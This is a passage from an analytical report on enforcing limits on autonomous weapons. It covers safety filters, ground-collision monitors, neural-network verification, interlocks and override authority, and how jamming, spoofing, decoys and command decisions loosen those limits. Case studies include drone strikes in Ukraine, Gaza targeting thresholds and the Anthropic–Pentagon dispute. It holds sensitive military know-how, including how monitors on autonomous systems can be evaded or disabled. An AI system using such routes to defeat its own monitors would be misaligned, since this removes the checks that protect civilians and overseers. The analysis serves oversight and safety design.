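where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 50 metres per second and 45 degrees of bank, R is 2,500 / 9.81, or about 255 metres. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary gets 255 metres closer before it is flying parallel to it. If its estimated position may be wrong by 150 metres, it must start the turn when it appears to be about 405 metres away.

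The designer can build this into the barrier function:

h = d − 255 × (1 − sin θ) − 150

where d is the estimated distance to the boundary in metres and θ is the angle the aircraft has already turned from its head-on course. At the start θ is 0, so h reaches 0 at 405 metres. By the time the aircraft has turned 30 degrees, it is 127.5 metres closer, but the rest of the turn also needs 127.5 metres less room. During the full turn h therefore stays constant, and the barrier condition holds without any braking.

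A smaller α makes the filter act earlier. In straight flight h falls by 50 metres per second, so with α = 1 the filter starts to act when h reaches 50 metres, at a distance of 455 metres from the boundary. With α = 0.1 it starts at 905 metres.

These figures assume still air and an aircraft that banks instantly. Two seconds spent rolling into the turn could use up another 100 metres, and a wind of 15 metres per second towards the boundary would add about 130 metres. Molnar and colleagues warn that their guarantee assumes no limits on control commands, and that it no longer holds if the commands are simply capped at what an aircraft can do.

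A dive has a similar point of no return. A munition diving vertically at a constant 100 metres per second, and able to pull 4 g, needs about 290 metres of height to level out. In the last three seconds of the dive, it is too late for a monitor to protect people below by making the munition pull up.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the best service record of these monitors. The US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's projected recovery path with a stored terrain map. If the path would hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the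 ground, while the instructor was shouting at the student over the radio.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. In development testing, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. If those recoveries count as independent trials, the failure rate under test conditions was below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence.

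The designers ranked preventing collisions last among their three main requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They had good reason, since one pilot predicted that a single false recovery would probably lead crews to switch the system off. They settled on a system that acts only in the last second and a half before recovery becomes impossible.

A monitor that blocks attacks can usually be more cautious than Auto GCAS, because a mistaken block means a missed target, whereas a false pull-up at low level can endanger a crew. Auto GCAS disengages if a supporting subsystem fails, because a pilot is still flying the aircraft, but an unsupervised weapon must not attack if its monitor fails.

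Auto GCAS also had an easier task than a weapon's monitor would, because the ground does not move and nobody was trying to deceive the system about where it was.

### Monitors on the X-62A

The X-62A's dogfights under learned controllers relied on several safeguards at once. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes how such safeguards would work together in a proposed test of a neural network on the X-62A or a Learjet. A filter would correct commands that risked a collision or crossed a boundary. If the aircraft still left a restricted range of flight conditions, automatic safety trips would disconnect both the network and the filter. That range was narrower than what the aircraft could survive, so that a safety pilot would have room to recover. The plan also allowed only daytime flights in good weather, with no other traffic nearby.

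According to Edwards Air Force Base, the X-62A's safety pilots never had to intervene during the 2023 dogfights. An unsupervised munition has no safety pilot, so its designers cannot use the X-62A's safety record to predict how safe their weapon will be.

The most direct test of a barrier-based filter took place on the same aircraft in September 2024. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a human pilot tried to break limits on area, altitude and g-force, sometimes all in one flight. The filter continuously simulated a 180-degree level turn as its backup. As the aircraft neared a limit, the filter gave more weight to the backup's commands and less to the pilot's. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its area and altitude limits, even when the pilot banked hard towards the boundary while flying alongside it.

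The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in more complicated ways than the model did. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits. Singletary and colleagues say that the guarantee depends on the model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. A hostile pilot is a demanding test, but 14 clean results would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%, and a trained policy might find weaknesses that a pilot would not think to look for.

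Testing has since moved to harder tasks and ordinary aircraft. In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (U.S. Air Force) reports that a second programme that month tested "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking operational limits set by their users. This is close to enforcing an envelope. The most useful result to publish would be how many attempted breaches the rules blocked and how many they missed. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a modified standard F-16, with a pilot aboard who can switch between human and AI control.

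### Proofs about the network itself

When a controller is a small neural network, engineers can sometimes prove that it obeys a rule, rather than relying only on an outside check. The standard example is an early neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks each take five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and score five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

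Each network has 300 artificial neurons, each of which is either off or passes its input on. That gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to test one by one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program that rules out huge groups of combinations at once. It proved, for example, that certain networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close, straight ahead and approaching. It also found an input for which one network broke a rule.

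Such a proof covers every input in the stated range, which no number of test flights can do. But it covers only the written rule, and most of these rules concerned a single piece of advice. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied an aircraft that followed the advice from moment to moment. They found that it could collide with another aircraft even when its sensors were perfect and the other aircraft only flew straight.

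Newer tools can handle much larger networks, but mostly for narrow questions, such as whether small changes to one image would alter its label. Proving that a network recognises every type K radar would require a mathematical description of which sensor readings come from such a radar, and nobody can write one.

### The monitor depends on the classifier

A monitor can enforce a limit only as well as it can determine whether the limit is being met. The five clauses of the sample order differ greatly in how well a monitor can check them.

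| Clause | What the monitor can test | Allowance for error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AREA | Estimated position of the target | A margin in metres |
| TIME | Clock and predicted end of the attack | A margin in seconds |
| COUNT | Attacks already begun | None, if the counter works |
| CLASS | The classifier's output | No dependable margin |
| RULES | Depends on the rule | Good for distances, poor for intent |

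Engineers can measure a navigation system's typical error and move a geographic boundary inwards by that much. Identifying a radar as military is an inference, and its errors have no comparable size from which to set a margin. If the classifier mislabels a ship's radar as the permitted type K with a score of 0.99, a monitor that relies on the label will let the attack go ahead. Raising the score threshold helps only while the scores remain as reliable as they were in testing.

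A second classifier inside the monitor can reduce false identifications, but it helps less if the two networks have similar training data, because they then tend to fail on the same objects. Suppose each mistakes 1% of other emitters for type K. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one in 10,000 of those emitters. If the second repeats half of the first's mistakes, both will be wrong about one in 200. Requiring both to agree also misses more real targets, since two independent classifiers that each detect 90% will agree on only 81%.

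A better monitor checks something physically different, such as whether a camera shows a radar antenna at the signal's source. It still combines two inferences, and neither establishes who owns the radar or who is standing beside it.

### Interlocks, arming and counters

Some safeguards need no model of the aircraft. An interlock prevents two states from occurring together, such as a lift moving with its doors open. Many combat aircraft have a landing gear switch that prevents weapons from being released while the aircraft's weight is on its wheels. Munition fuzes commonly have two independent safety features that respond to different physical effects of launch, such as acceleration and airflow, so a knock in storage does not arm them.

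Designers could apply the same principle to an envelope by giving the policy no direct connection to the firing circuit. The policy would send a request to a separate arming unit, which would have its own clock and navigation receiver and would power the circuit only when its own tests passed. At 10:00 a hardware timer would cut that power, whatever the software was doing.

The monitor has to be separate enough from the policy that a single fault cannot defeat both. Suppose a policy attempts a breach in one mission in 100, and the arming unit fails to stop one attempt in 1,000. If the failures are independent, one mission in 100,000 ends in a breach. If both units share a navigation receiver that causes a breach in one mission in 1,000, the breach rate is at least 100 times higher. False position signals could have the same effect even if each unit had its own receiver.

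Militaries can also divide the authority to arm a weapon. Some nuclear weapons have coded locks, so the unit that holds the weapon cannot use it without a code from higher command. If a drone will lose its communications link, someone must enter the code before launch. The lock prevents a crew from attacking on its own authority, but it adds no judgement at the moment of the strike.

The simplest limit on attacks is the number of weapons aboard. A loitering munition can attack only once, and a drone with two missiles can attack at most twice. A gun with hundreds of rounds needs a counter, which should add one when an attack begins, since even a failed attack endangers people. The counter must also keep its value through a loss of power, or a restart in flight would allow the weapon its full number of attacks again.

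Counters and timers are worth having because they limit the damage when the classifier is wrong and because engineers can test them almost completely, although they do nothing to make an attack correct.

### Who may switch a monitor off

F-16 pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, interrupt a recovery or choose smaller safety margins for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report in a 2021 tutorial that the off switch was important in winning pilots' trust. Giving pilots this control is sensible because the system's main purpose is to save them. A monitor on an armed drone mostly protects people on the ground, and the crew has the strongest motive to disable it because they want the attack to succeed.

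The captain of a ship needs to be able to override the monitor on its missile defence, because the crew could die if the monitor is faulty. This reason doesn't apply to a hunt for radars before a raid, where a blocked attack usually means only that the aircraft must take another route or wait.

For weapons of that kind, designers could wire the firing circuit through the monitor, so that switching off the monitor also removes the power to fire. A commander who distrusted the monitor could recall the weapon or use a different one, but could not send it out armed and unmonitored. An override that leaves the weapon armed should require two people and leave a record that neither can erase, and the policy should have no access to the override.

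Even with the switch locked, whoever loads the limits can effectively disable the monitor by setting them too loosely. A monitor with a boundary 1,000 kilometres wide and a time limit of a month would pass every self-test but block almost nothing.

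## Jamming, deception and lost communications

Software can check whether a limit is met only by using information the weapon measures or receives, so an enemy who cannot change the limits can attack that information instead. Jamming drowns out a radio signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Decoys are objects that look like targets to the weapon's sensors.

### Losing track of position

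When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a weapon usually falls back on inertial navigation, which measures acceleration and rotation to track movement from the last known position. Jamming does not affect these measurements, but their errors accumulate. A constant error b in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½bt² after t seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, is plausible for small, cheap sensors and produces a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. The much more expensive systems in airliners typically drift by about one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) an hour.

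Suppose the drone in the sample order has a good inertial system, and the standard deviation of its position error at right angles to the boundary grows by 1 kilometre an hour. The safety margin inside the boundary must also grow to keep the chance of attacking a radar outside the square at one in 1,000.

| Time without satellite navigation | Margin | Area where attacks are still allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
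| None | 0.3 km | 88 km² |
| 30 minutes | 1.6 km | 47 km² |
| 1 hour | 3.1 km | 14 km² |
| 1 hour 37 minutes | 5 km | None |

Jamming can therefore cause a weapon with a properly cautious margin to stop attacking well before its four hours are up. With a fixed margin, the weapon would keep attacking, and a breach would become steadily more likely.

Spoofing is more dangerous because the receiver still reports a position. If false signals shift the estimate 3 kilometres to the west, a radar 2 kilometres beyond the eastern boundary appears to be 1 kilometre inside it, and AREA is evaluated as true. A safety margin sized for random error does not protect against a deliberate shift like this. The monitor can compare the satellite and inertial positions and treat a large disagreement as "unknown", but the inertial error grows with time, so the comparison becomes less sensitive.

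Cameras can help a drone track its position when satellite navigation is jammed. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. The Molfar Intelligence Institute notes in a study of Russian weapons that American Tomahawk cruise missiles used an early form of this technique in the 1980s. Each good match resets the accumulated position error, so a jammed drone can both navigate and keep to a geographic boundary. The technique works less well over snow, open water or a town that shelling has changed since the images were taken.

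A time limit is much less exposed to jamming and deception, because the weapon can keep time with an ordinary quartz clock, which drifts by only a second or two a day. The weapon should rely on that clock and not accept the time from a satellite signal that may be false.

### What decoys do to a class limit

Decoys reduce the share of a classifier's matches that are correct by adding objects that resemble its targets. With 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, about 90% of the matches made by the improved classifier in the earlier example were correct. If the enemy adds 40 dummy launchers and the classifier matches them as often as real ones, it will make 9 correct matches, 36 matches with dummies and about one with an ordinary vehicle. Only about 20% of its matches are then correct, and a weapon limited to two attacks has roughly a one-in-three chance of hitting at least one real launcher.

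The law of war permits decoys as a ruse, and they fool human crews as well as automated weapons. Striking a decoy in an empty field only wastes a munition, but striking one beside a house can kill people for almost no military gain. Planners who expect decoys should therefore reduce the military advantage they anticipate from each strike. If only one in five objects that a weapon identifies as a launcher is real, attacking such an object offers about a fifth of the expected advantage of attacking a known launcher, and much less civilian harm would be proportionate.

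Deception can also make a real launcher look like something outside the permitted class, so the class limit stops the weapon from attacking it. Disguise puts civilians at risk mainly if the attacker responds by loosening the target profile to include disguised launchers, because more ordinary lorries would then match it too.

### When the weapon cannot ask

Under the US directive's stop-or-ask rule, a weapon that cannot keep to its limits must stop if jamming has cut its link to the operator. An enemy can therefore defeat the weapon without shooting it down, and one jammer may stop every such weapon within range.

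Jamming favours weapons that can keep working after they lose their link. Breaking Defense (2025) reports estimates by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that autonomous guidance raises a Ukrainian drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Bondar thought Ukraine wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance, up from 0.5%. These are wartime estimates, not controlled trial results, and a "hit" normally means striking an object that a person chose. They show how many hits a force loses if its drones stop when the link fails, but not how well software chooses targets.

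Stopping is only one of several possible fallbacks.

| Fallback | What the enemy gains by jamming | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash or self-destruct | The loss of the weapon | It may come down in the wrong place |
| Return | No attack while the jamming lasts | It may not find its way back |
| Hold, circling until the link recovers | A delay, until fuel runs low | The planners' checks get older |
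| Continue under a narrower envelope | Fewer places and targets to defend | Nobody can stop a mistaken attack |
| Continue unchanged | Nothing | The same, over the whole envelope |

The three cautious options also depend on information that jamming may have blocked. A drone that has lost its position fix cannot reliably find its recovery point or the empty ground where planners meant it to crash.

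Continuing under a narrower envelope is often the best compromise. Suppose each of 100 drone sorties would find one radar, and jamming cuts the link in 60 of them. If those 60 drones stop, the force finds only 40 radars. If they continue unchanged, it finds all 100, but at the earlier rate of 0.016 wrongful attacks per sortie, the expected number from the jammed flights is 0.96. If they continue in half the area for one hour instead of four, that number falls to an eighth, or 0.12. The jammed drones might still find 30 of their 60 radars if planners know where and when radars usually appear.

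The narrower envelope must lie entirely inside the one that applied before the link failed. Otherwise, enemy jamming, a broken radio or a crew switching the radio off could loosen the weapon's limits. Planners must also check the narrower envelope assuming that nobody will be watching. In a town, they may find that no area is small enough to pass this check, in which case the weapon should stop, even though this benefits the enemy.

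### Finishing an attack without a link

Most of the autonomy in Ukraine has been limited to finishing an attack on a target an operator has already chosen. The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify targets. A year later Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported that people still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch of the flight.

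*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that small quadcopters received this guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters in November 2025 that a strike 20 kilometres away, on what appeared to be a Russian tank, would have been impossible without the guidance.

The standard version of Russia's cheap Molniya drone follows a moving object that stands out from its background but does not classify it, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model in September 2025. A tracker of this kind cannot by itself be limited to one type of target. If the chosen lorry passes behind a bus and the tracker picks up the bus, nothing on board can detect the mistake.

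Ukraine used more than 10,000 American-made Hornet loitering munitions in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Janes says the Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. But "targeting" could mean either that software chose the target or that it helped an operator choose, and the total does not separate the two.

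### Russia's V2U

The V2U, a Russian munition with a 2.9 kg warhead, can search for and select targets by itself, according to Ukrainian military intelligence. Its first known combat use was in February 2025, and by mid-May Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, according to the Ukrainian drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov, cited in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The V2U compares its camera's view with images stored on a 128-gigabyte drive. It has only one satellite receiver, probably because Ukrainian jamming led Russia to give up on satellite navigation, Ukrainian intelligence suggests in *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*.

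According to CSIS, V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, through which an operator could fly them, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link. This is the best evidence of autonomy, because without a link a person could not have chosen a target after launch. The drones could still have been flying to targets that someone chose beforehand.

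The most cited V2U attack came earlier, in May 2025, when seven of the drones struck the village of Velykyi Burluk. Beskrestnov said they had detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. CSIS describes the drones as departing from a planned mission on their own. They may have, but an operator could also have redirected them, since drones recovered weeks later still had modems. If software chose the targets, it may have mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to attack both. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that it is unclear what the V2U has been trained to engage. Without the target list, nobody outside Russia can tell whether the attack exceeded the authority delegated to the drones or fell within it.

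### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Investigators know more about an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone with a more advanced guidance system killed three civilians at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that it then chose its exact target, probably the propane tanks, but hit a wall instead.

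Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes findings that the drones had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas, and that the group of about six was sending no radio signals. The computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its terrain images and the code for the targets it sought. This evidence is better than that for most such attacks, though it comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

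People had selected the petrol station and the drone picked out a tank there, which is closer to choosing an aiming point than to the full autonomy described in news reports. The US definition might even class the drone as semi-autonomous. The most serious fault was the human choice of targets. Ukrainian officials say Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, so perfect enforcement of the limits would not have protected anyone.

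Leaving out the antenna has a second advantage for the attacker. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving car on Kharkiv road and killed man* explains that the drone gives off no emissions to detect, so Ukraine has to shoot it down. But a receive-only radio could pick up a recall order without transmitting anything that would reveal the drone. It could stop an attack after a ceasefire wherever jamming did not block the signal.

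### Claims from Bakhmut and Libya

Ukraine has tried less restricted weapons too. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), a Ukrainian company sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut in a 2024 trial with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Like a minefield, the drones were limited to an area but had almost no limit on the type of target. *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* (AVBrief) reports that the claim comes from the company's owner, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and that the drones had no video feed or other link. They therefore could not send back a record of what they attacked.

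The company has not repeated the trial. Small Wars Journal says Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. But Meduza reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, recently removed as defence minister, said in summer 2026 that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Either the rule allows exceptions for tests or the government has relaxed it.

Turkish Kargu-2 drones described in a 2021 UN report reportedly attacked in Libya without a data link, which led some analysts to suggest that they had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes, according to Just Security.

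A Kargu-2 could have attacked without a link to its operator either by choosing its own target or by finishing an attack on a target the operator had already locked on to, as many drones in Ukraine now do. Investigators would need mission software, logs or testimony from the crew to tell which happened, and none of these is public. The case therefore cannot count as a confirmed autonomous attack, and STM's account of how the drone was meant to be used does not prove what happened in Libya.

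### Limits the enemy knows

An enemy who learns a weapon's limits can evade it without interfering with its sensors. The enemy can place a radar 300 metres outside the square or start transmitting at 10:05. If the target class covers only purpose-built launchers, the enemy can mount rockets on ordinary lorries. It can also park a launcher inside the no-attack zone around a hospital. Pilots under strict orders face the same tactics, but they can report the launcher and ask for new orders, whereas a weapon without a communications link will pass it by every time.

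The law of war forbids using civilians or hospitals to shield military targets. If the enemy does so, the attacker must still take precautions and weigh the civilian harm. Keeping the no-attack zones closes only a small area to automated attack. Five hospitals with a 500-metre zone around each take up about 4 square kilometres, or 4% of the sample square. A force can watch those few places with reconnaissance aircraft and leave any decision to attack there to a person.

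These tactics are the main argument for keeping the limits secret. While the mission lasts, the coordinates, hours, confidence thresholds and list of radar signatures are more useful to an enemy than to anyone else. But an enemy may learn them from the first weapon that crashes. The Zaporizhzhia drone's terrain images and target types could be recovered because nobody had encrypted them. Even with encryption, an enemy can infer some limits by recording where and when attacks occur. A limit that protects civilians only while it stays secret is therefore a poor one.

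Disclosing a weapon's limits also has benefits. Civilians can keep away from an area only if someone warns them, and soldiers can surrender to a machine only if they know which signals it accepts. A rival that knows what triggers a weapon can avoid setting it off by accident in a crisis. Publication also lets outsiders judge whether the limits were lawful, which they cannot do for the V2U.

Most of these benefits do not require publishing the details that would help an enemy. A government could publish the classes of target it permits, its rule on attacking people, the surrender signals its weapons accept and the principle that losing a link never widens their authority. It could keep exact boundaries, hours and thresholds secret until the mission ends, then give them to investigators. Publishing the permitted classes would still help an enemy choose which vehicles to use, but would also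 tell civilians which ones to avoid. Warnings are the hardest to reconcile with secrecy, because a warning precise enough to be useful reveals roughly where and when the weapon will search.

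## How commanders and institutions widen limits

The force that owns a weapon can widen its limits directly, without causing the weapon to misjudge them as an enemy might. The weapon can then attack in more places, at more hours or against more kinds of object. Monitoring systems detect no fault, because staff loaded the new limits correctly.

### Six ways to loosen an envelope

| Route | Example with the sample order | Who can take it |
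| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed setting | Staff lower the confidence threshold for type K | Whoever loads the software |
| Wider target list | Planners add a second type of radar | The commander, if the weapon's approval allows it |
| Renewed time window | The commander signs the same four hours again every morning | The commander |
| Reclassification | Staff describe all type K radars in the square as one "specific target group" | Legal or programme staff |
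| Waiver | The weapon goes into service without its senior review | The Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Faster review | Reviewers rely on tests of an earlier version | The officials who run the review |

A changed setting is the hardest to notice because the written order stays the same. In the earlier example of launchers among 1,000 vehicles, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 added two launchers to the matches, but also about nine ordinary vehicles.

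Renewing a time window is good practice if someone checks the ground again each morning. Otherwise, the commander is relying on the previous day's check. At the earlier rate of one relevant change every ten hours, the chance that no such change has occurred within 24 hours of a check is about 9%.

US policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. These reviews would catch some of these changes, but as Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* points out, lawyers have not settled how much a weapon must change to count as new. A retrained classifier probably qualifies, but a lower threshold on the same classifier might not, even if it has a larger effect on who gets hit.

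### Civilian-harm thresholds in Gaza

The best-documented recent change to preset limits occurred during Israel's war in Gaza. The case shows how a force can change a limit it has set in advance, such as a ceiling on expected civilian deaths. An automated weapon could apply the same kind of limit, but people approved the strikes in Gaza, so the case is not evidence about autonomous weapons.

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives each. In earlier rounds of fighting, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, though they could sometimes risk five and, rarely, ten or more. An order on 8 October capped the number of civilians whom strikes could endanger at 500 a day, and commanders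 removed that cap two days later. From November, Israel halved the limit of 20 for some strikes on low-ranking fighters, though the rules stayed looser than before the war.

The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had consistently followed the law. Because of this acknowledgment, the rule change is fairly well established.

Reports about the software are more contested. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza as likely militants. One source said it had marked up to 37,000 people, but that the number changed depending on where officers "set the bar" for a Hamas operative. When they set it low, the system also picked out police and civil defence workers. Sources said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name. The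 military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Suppose the sample order had included a ceiling on civilian deaths. In the earlier example with ten possible radar sites, a strike at the tenth would kill about 20 people in a block of flats. A ceiling of five deaths would rule out that strike, while a ceiling of 20 would allow it. Raising the ceiling changes one number in a file and leaves the area, hours and target class the same.

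Human approval does not necessarily correct for such a change. Witnesses told Congress in September that approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who has 20 seconds for each target can do little more than confirm that it falls within the threshold, so the person who set the threshold has made most of the decision.

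### Eisenhower's advance authority

President Eisenhower's instructions on nuclear weapons show how emergency authority can outlast the judgement behind it. He gave senior commanders advance permission to use them because a Soviet attack might kill the president or cut communications. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Even so, Kennedy appears to have left the authority in place, and it was still in force under President Johnson in 1964.

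Physical control was weak too. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in late 1960 found US nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with little more than a single American sentry to prevent their use. This was a problem of custody rather than pre-delegation, but it meant written conditions were sometimes almost the only safeguard. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe.

Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2012 describe a further review in October 1968. The standing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even a conventional or accidental one. They targeted both countries even though the two had been openly hostile to each other for years. Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited response.

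The instructions had therefore become outdated as well as too broad, and because they were secret, no one outside a small circle could point this out. Limits can also tighten. Two presidents imposed stricter controls after officials reviewed the existing ones, though the second correction took most of a decade.

### Leaving the mine ban

Five states bordering Russia have openly removed a limit on the class of target by leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Their governments argued that Russia, which never joined, could use mines against them while they could not use mines in return. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and a state's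 withdrawal cannot take effect while that state is at war.

Anti-vehicle mines have a target profile that mostly excludes people on foot. A state that leaves the treaty is no longer limited to them and may also lay anti-personnel mines. Amended Protocol II still binds the five states, so its rules on fences and self-destruction apply to any anti-personnel mines they lay.

These withdrawals differ from a headquarters quietly extending an order. Parliaments reconsidered the judgement behind the limit in debates and votes, and the treaty required six months' notice. Critics can still object that parliaments were judging the threat of invasion, whereas a mine without a timer can remain dangerous for decades after that threat has passed.

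### The dispute with Anthropic

The most public US dispute of 2026 concerned a limit set by a supplier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeal court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers. But its contracts still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department that its AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused on the 26th.

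President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and in March the department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and described the government's supporting record as "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked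 the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

The government argues that operational control belongs to the president and the department and "not a tech company", in the words of Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The appeals court's majority took seriously the danger that an over-restricted model might shut down during an operation. Earlier in the case, the court had contrasted the financial harm to one company with the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

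In a statement about the dispute, Anthropic accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" for national defence but argued that today's frontier AI is too unreliable to run them. It said it had offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department had not accepted.

The government is right that a company is poorly placed to maintain such limits. Voters cannot remove it, it can change its terms in the next contract, and its refusal does not bind its competitors. But a contract that allows "any lawful use" leaves only the limits in law and in the department's own policy. No US statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite its policy, so the company's restriction was one of the few limits on this use that the department could not loosen by itself. Removing it does not authorise any weapon, since the directive's senior review still applies.

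### Counter-drone weapons

In a memorandum dated 28 September and released on 2 October, Hegseth also called for the military to approve counter-drone weapons faster (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The memorandum leaves existing policies on operational use unchanged, according to the department's release, reproduced in *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), so it does not change who may authorise automatic fire.

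A corrected copy followed on 5 November. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, it removes references to a deputy general counsel and sends completed legal reviews through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force, JIATF-401. None of the reported corrections concerns who may open fire or whether a person must approve it.

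The memorandum gives reviewers an incentive to approve requests to use counter-drone systems, because a denial takes more paperwork and explanation than an approval. Anyone who denies a request must document the reasons and send them to the task force, but the release lists no matching duty to explain an approval. If an authority has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

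The pressure has a sensible basis, because drones have repeatedly flown over US bases and a slow approval can leave a base undefended. The memorandum also encourages approvals that are conditional or expire after a set time, which are safer than permanent ones. Requiring a short written reason for both approvals and denials would remove most of the bias and take little time.

Hegseth had actually widened counter-drone authority ten months earlier, on 8 December 2025, when he signed new guidance for bases in the United States that replaced about ten older memoranda.

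| Limit | Change in December 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Area | Commanders may act beyond the base's fence line |
| Target class | Unauthorised surveillance of a designated site now counts as a threat |
| Rules of engagement | Commanders judge threats by the "totality of circumstances" |
| Who decides what to protect | Service secretaries, who may delegate this to service chiefs |

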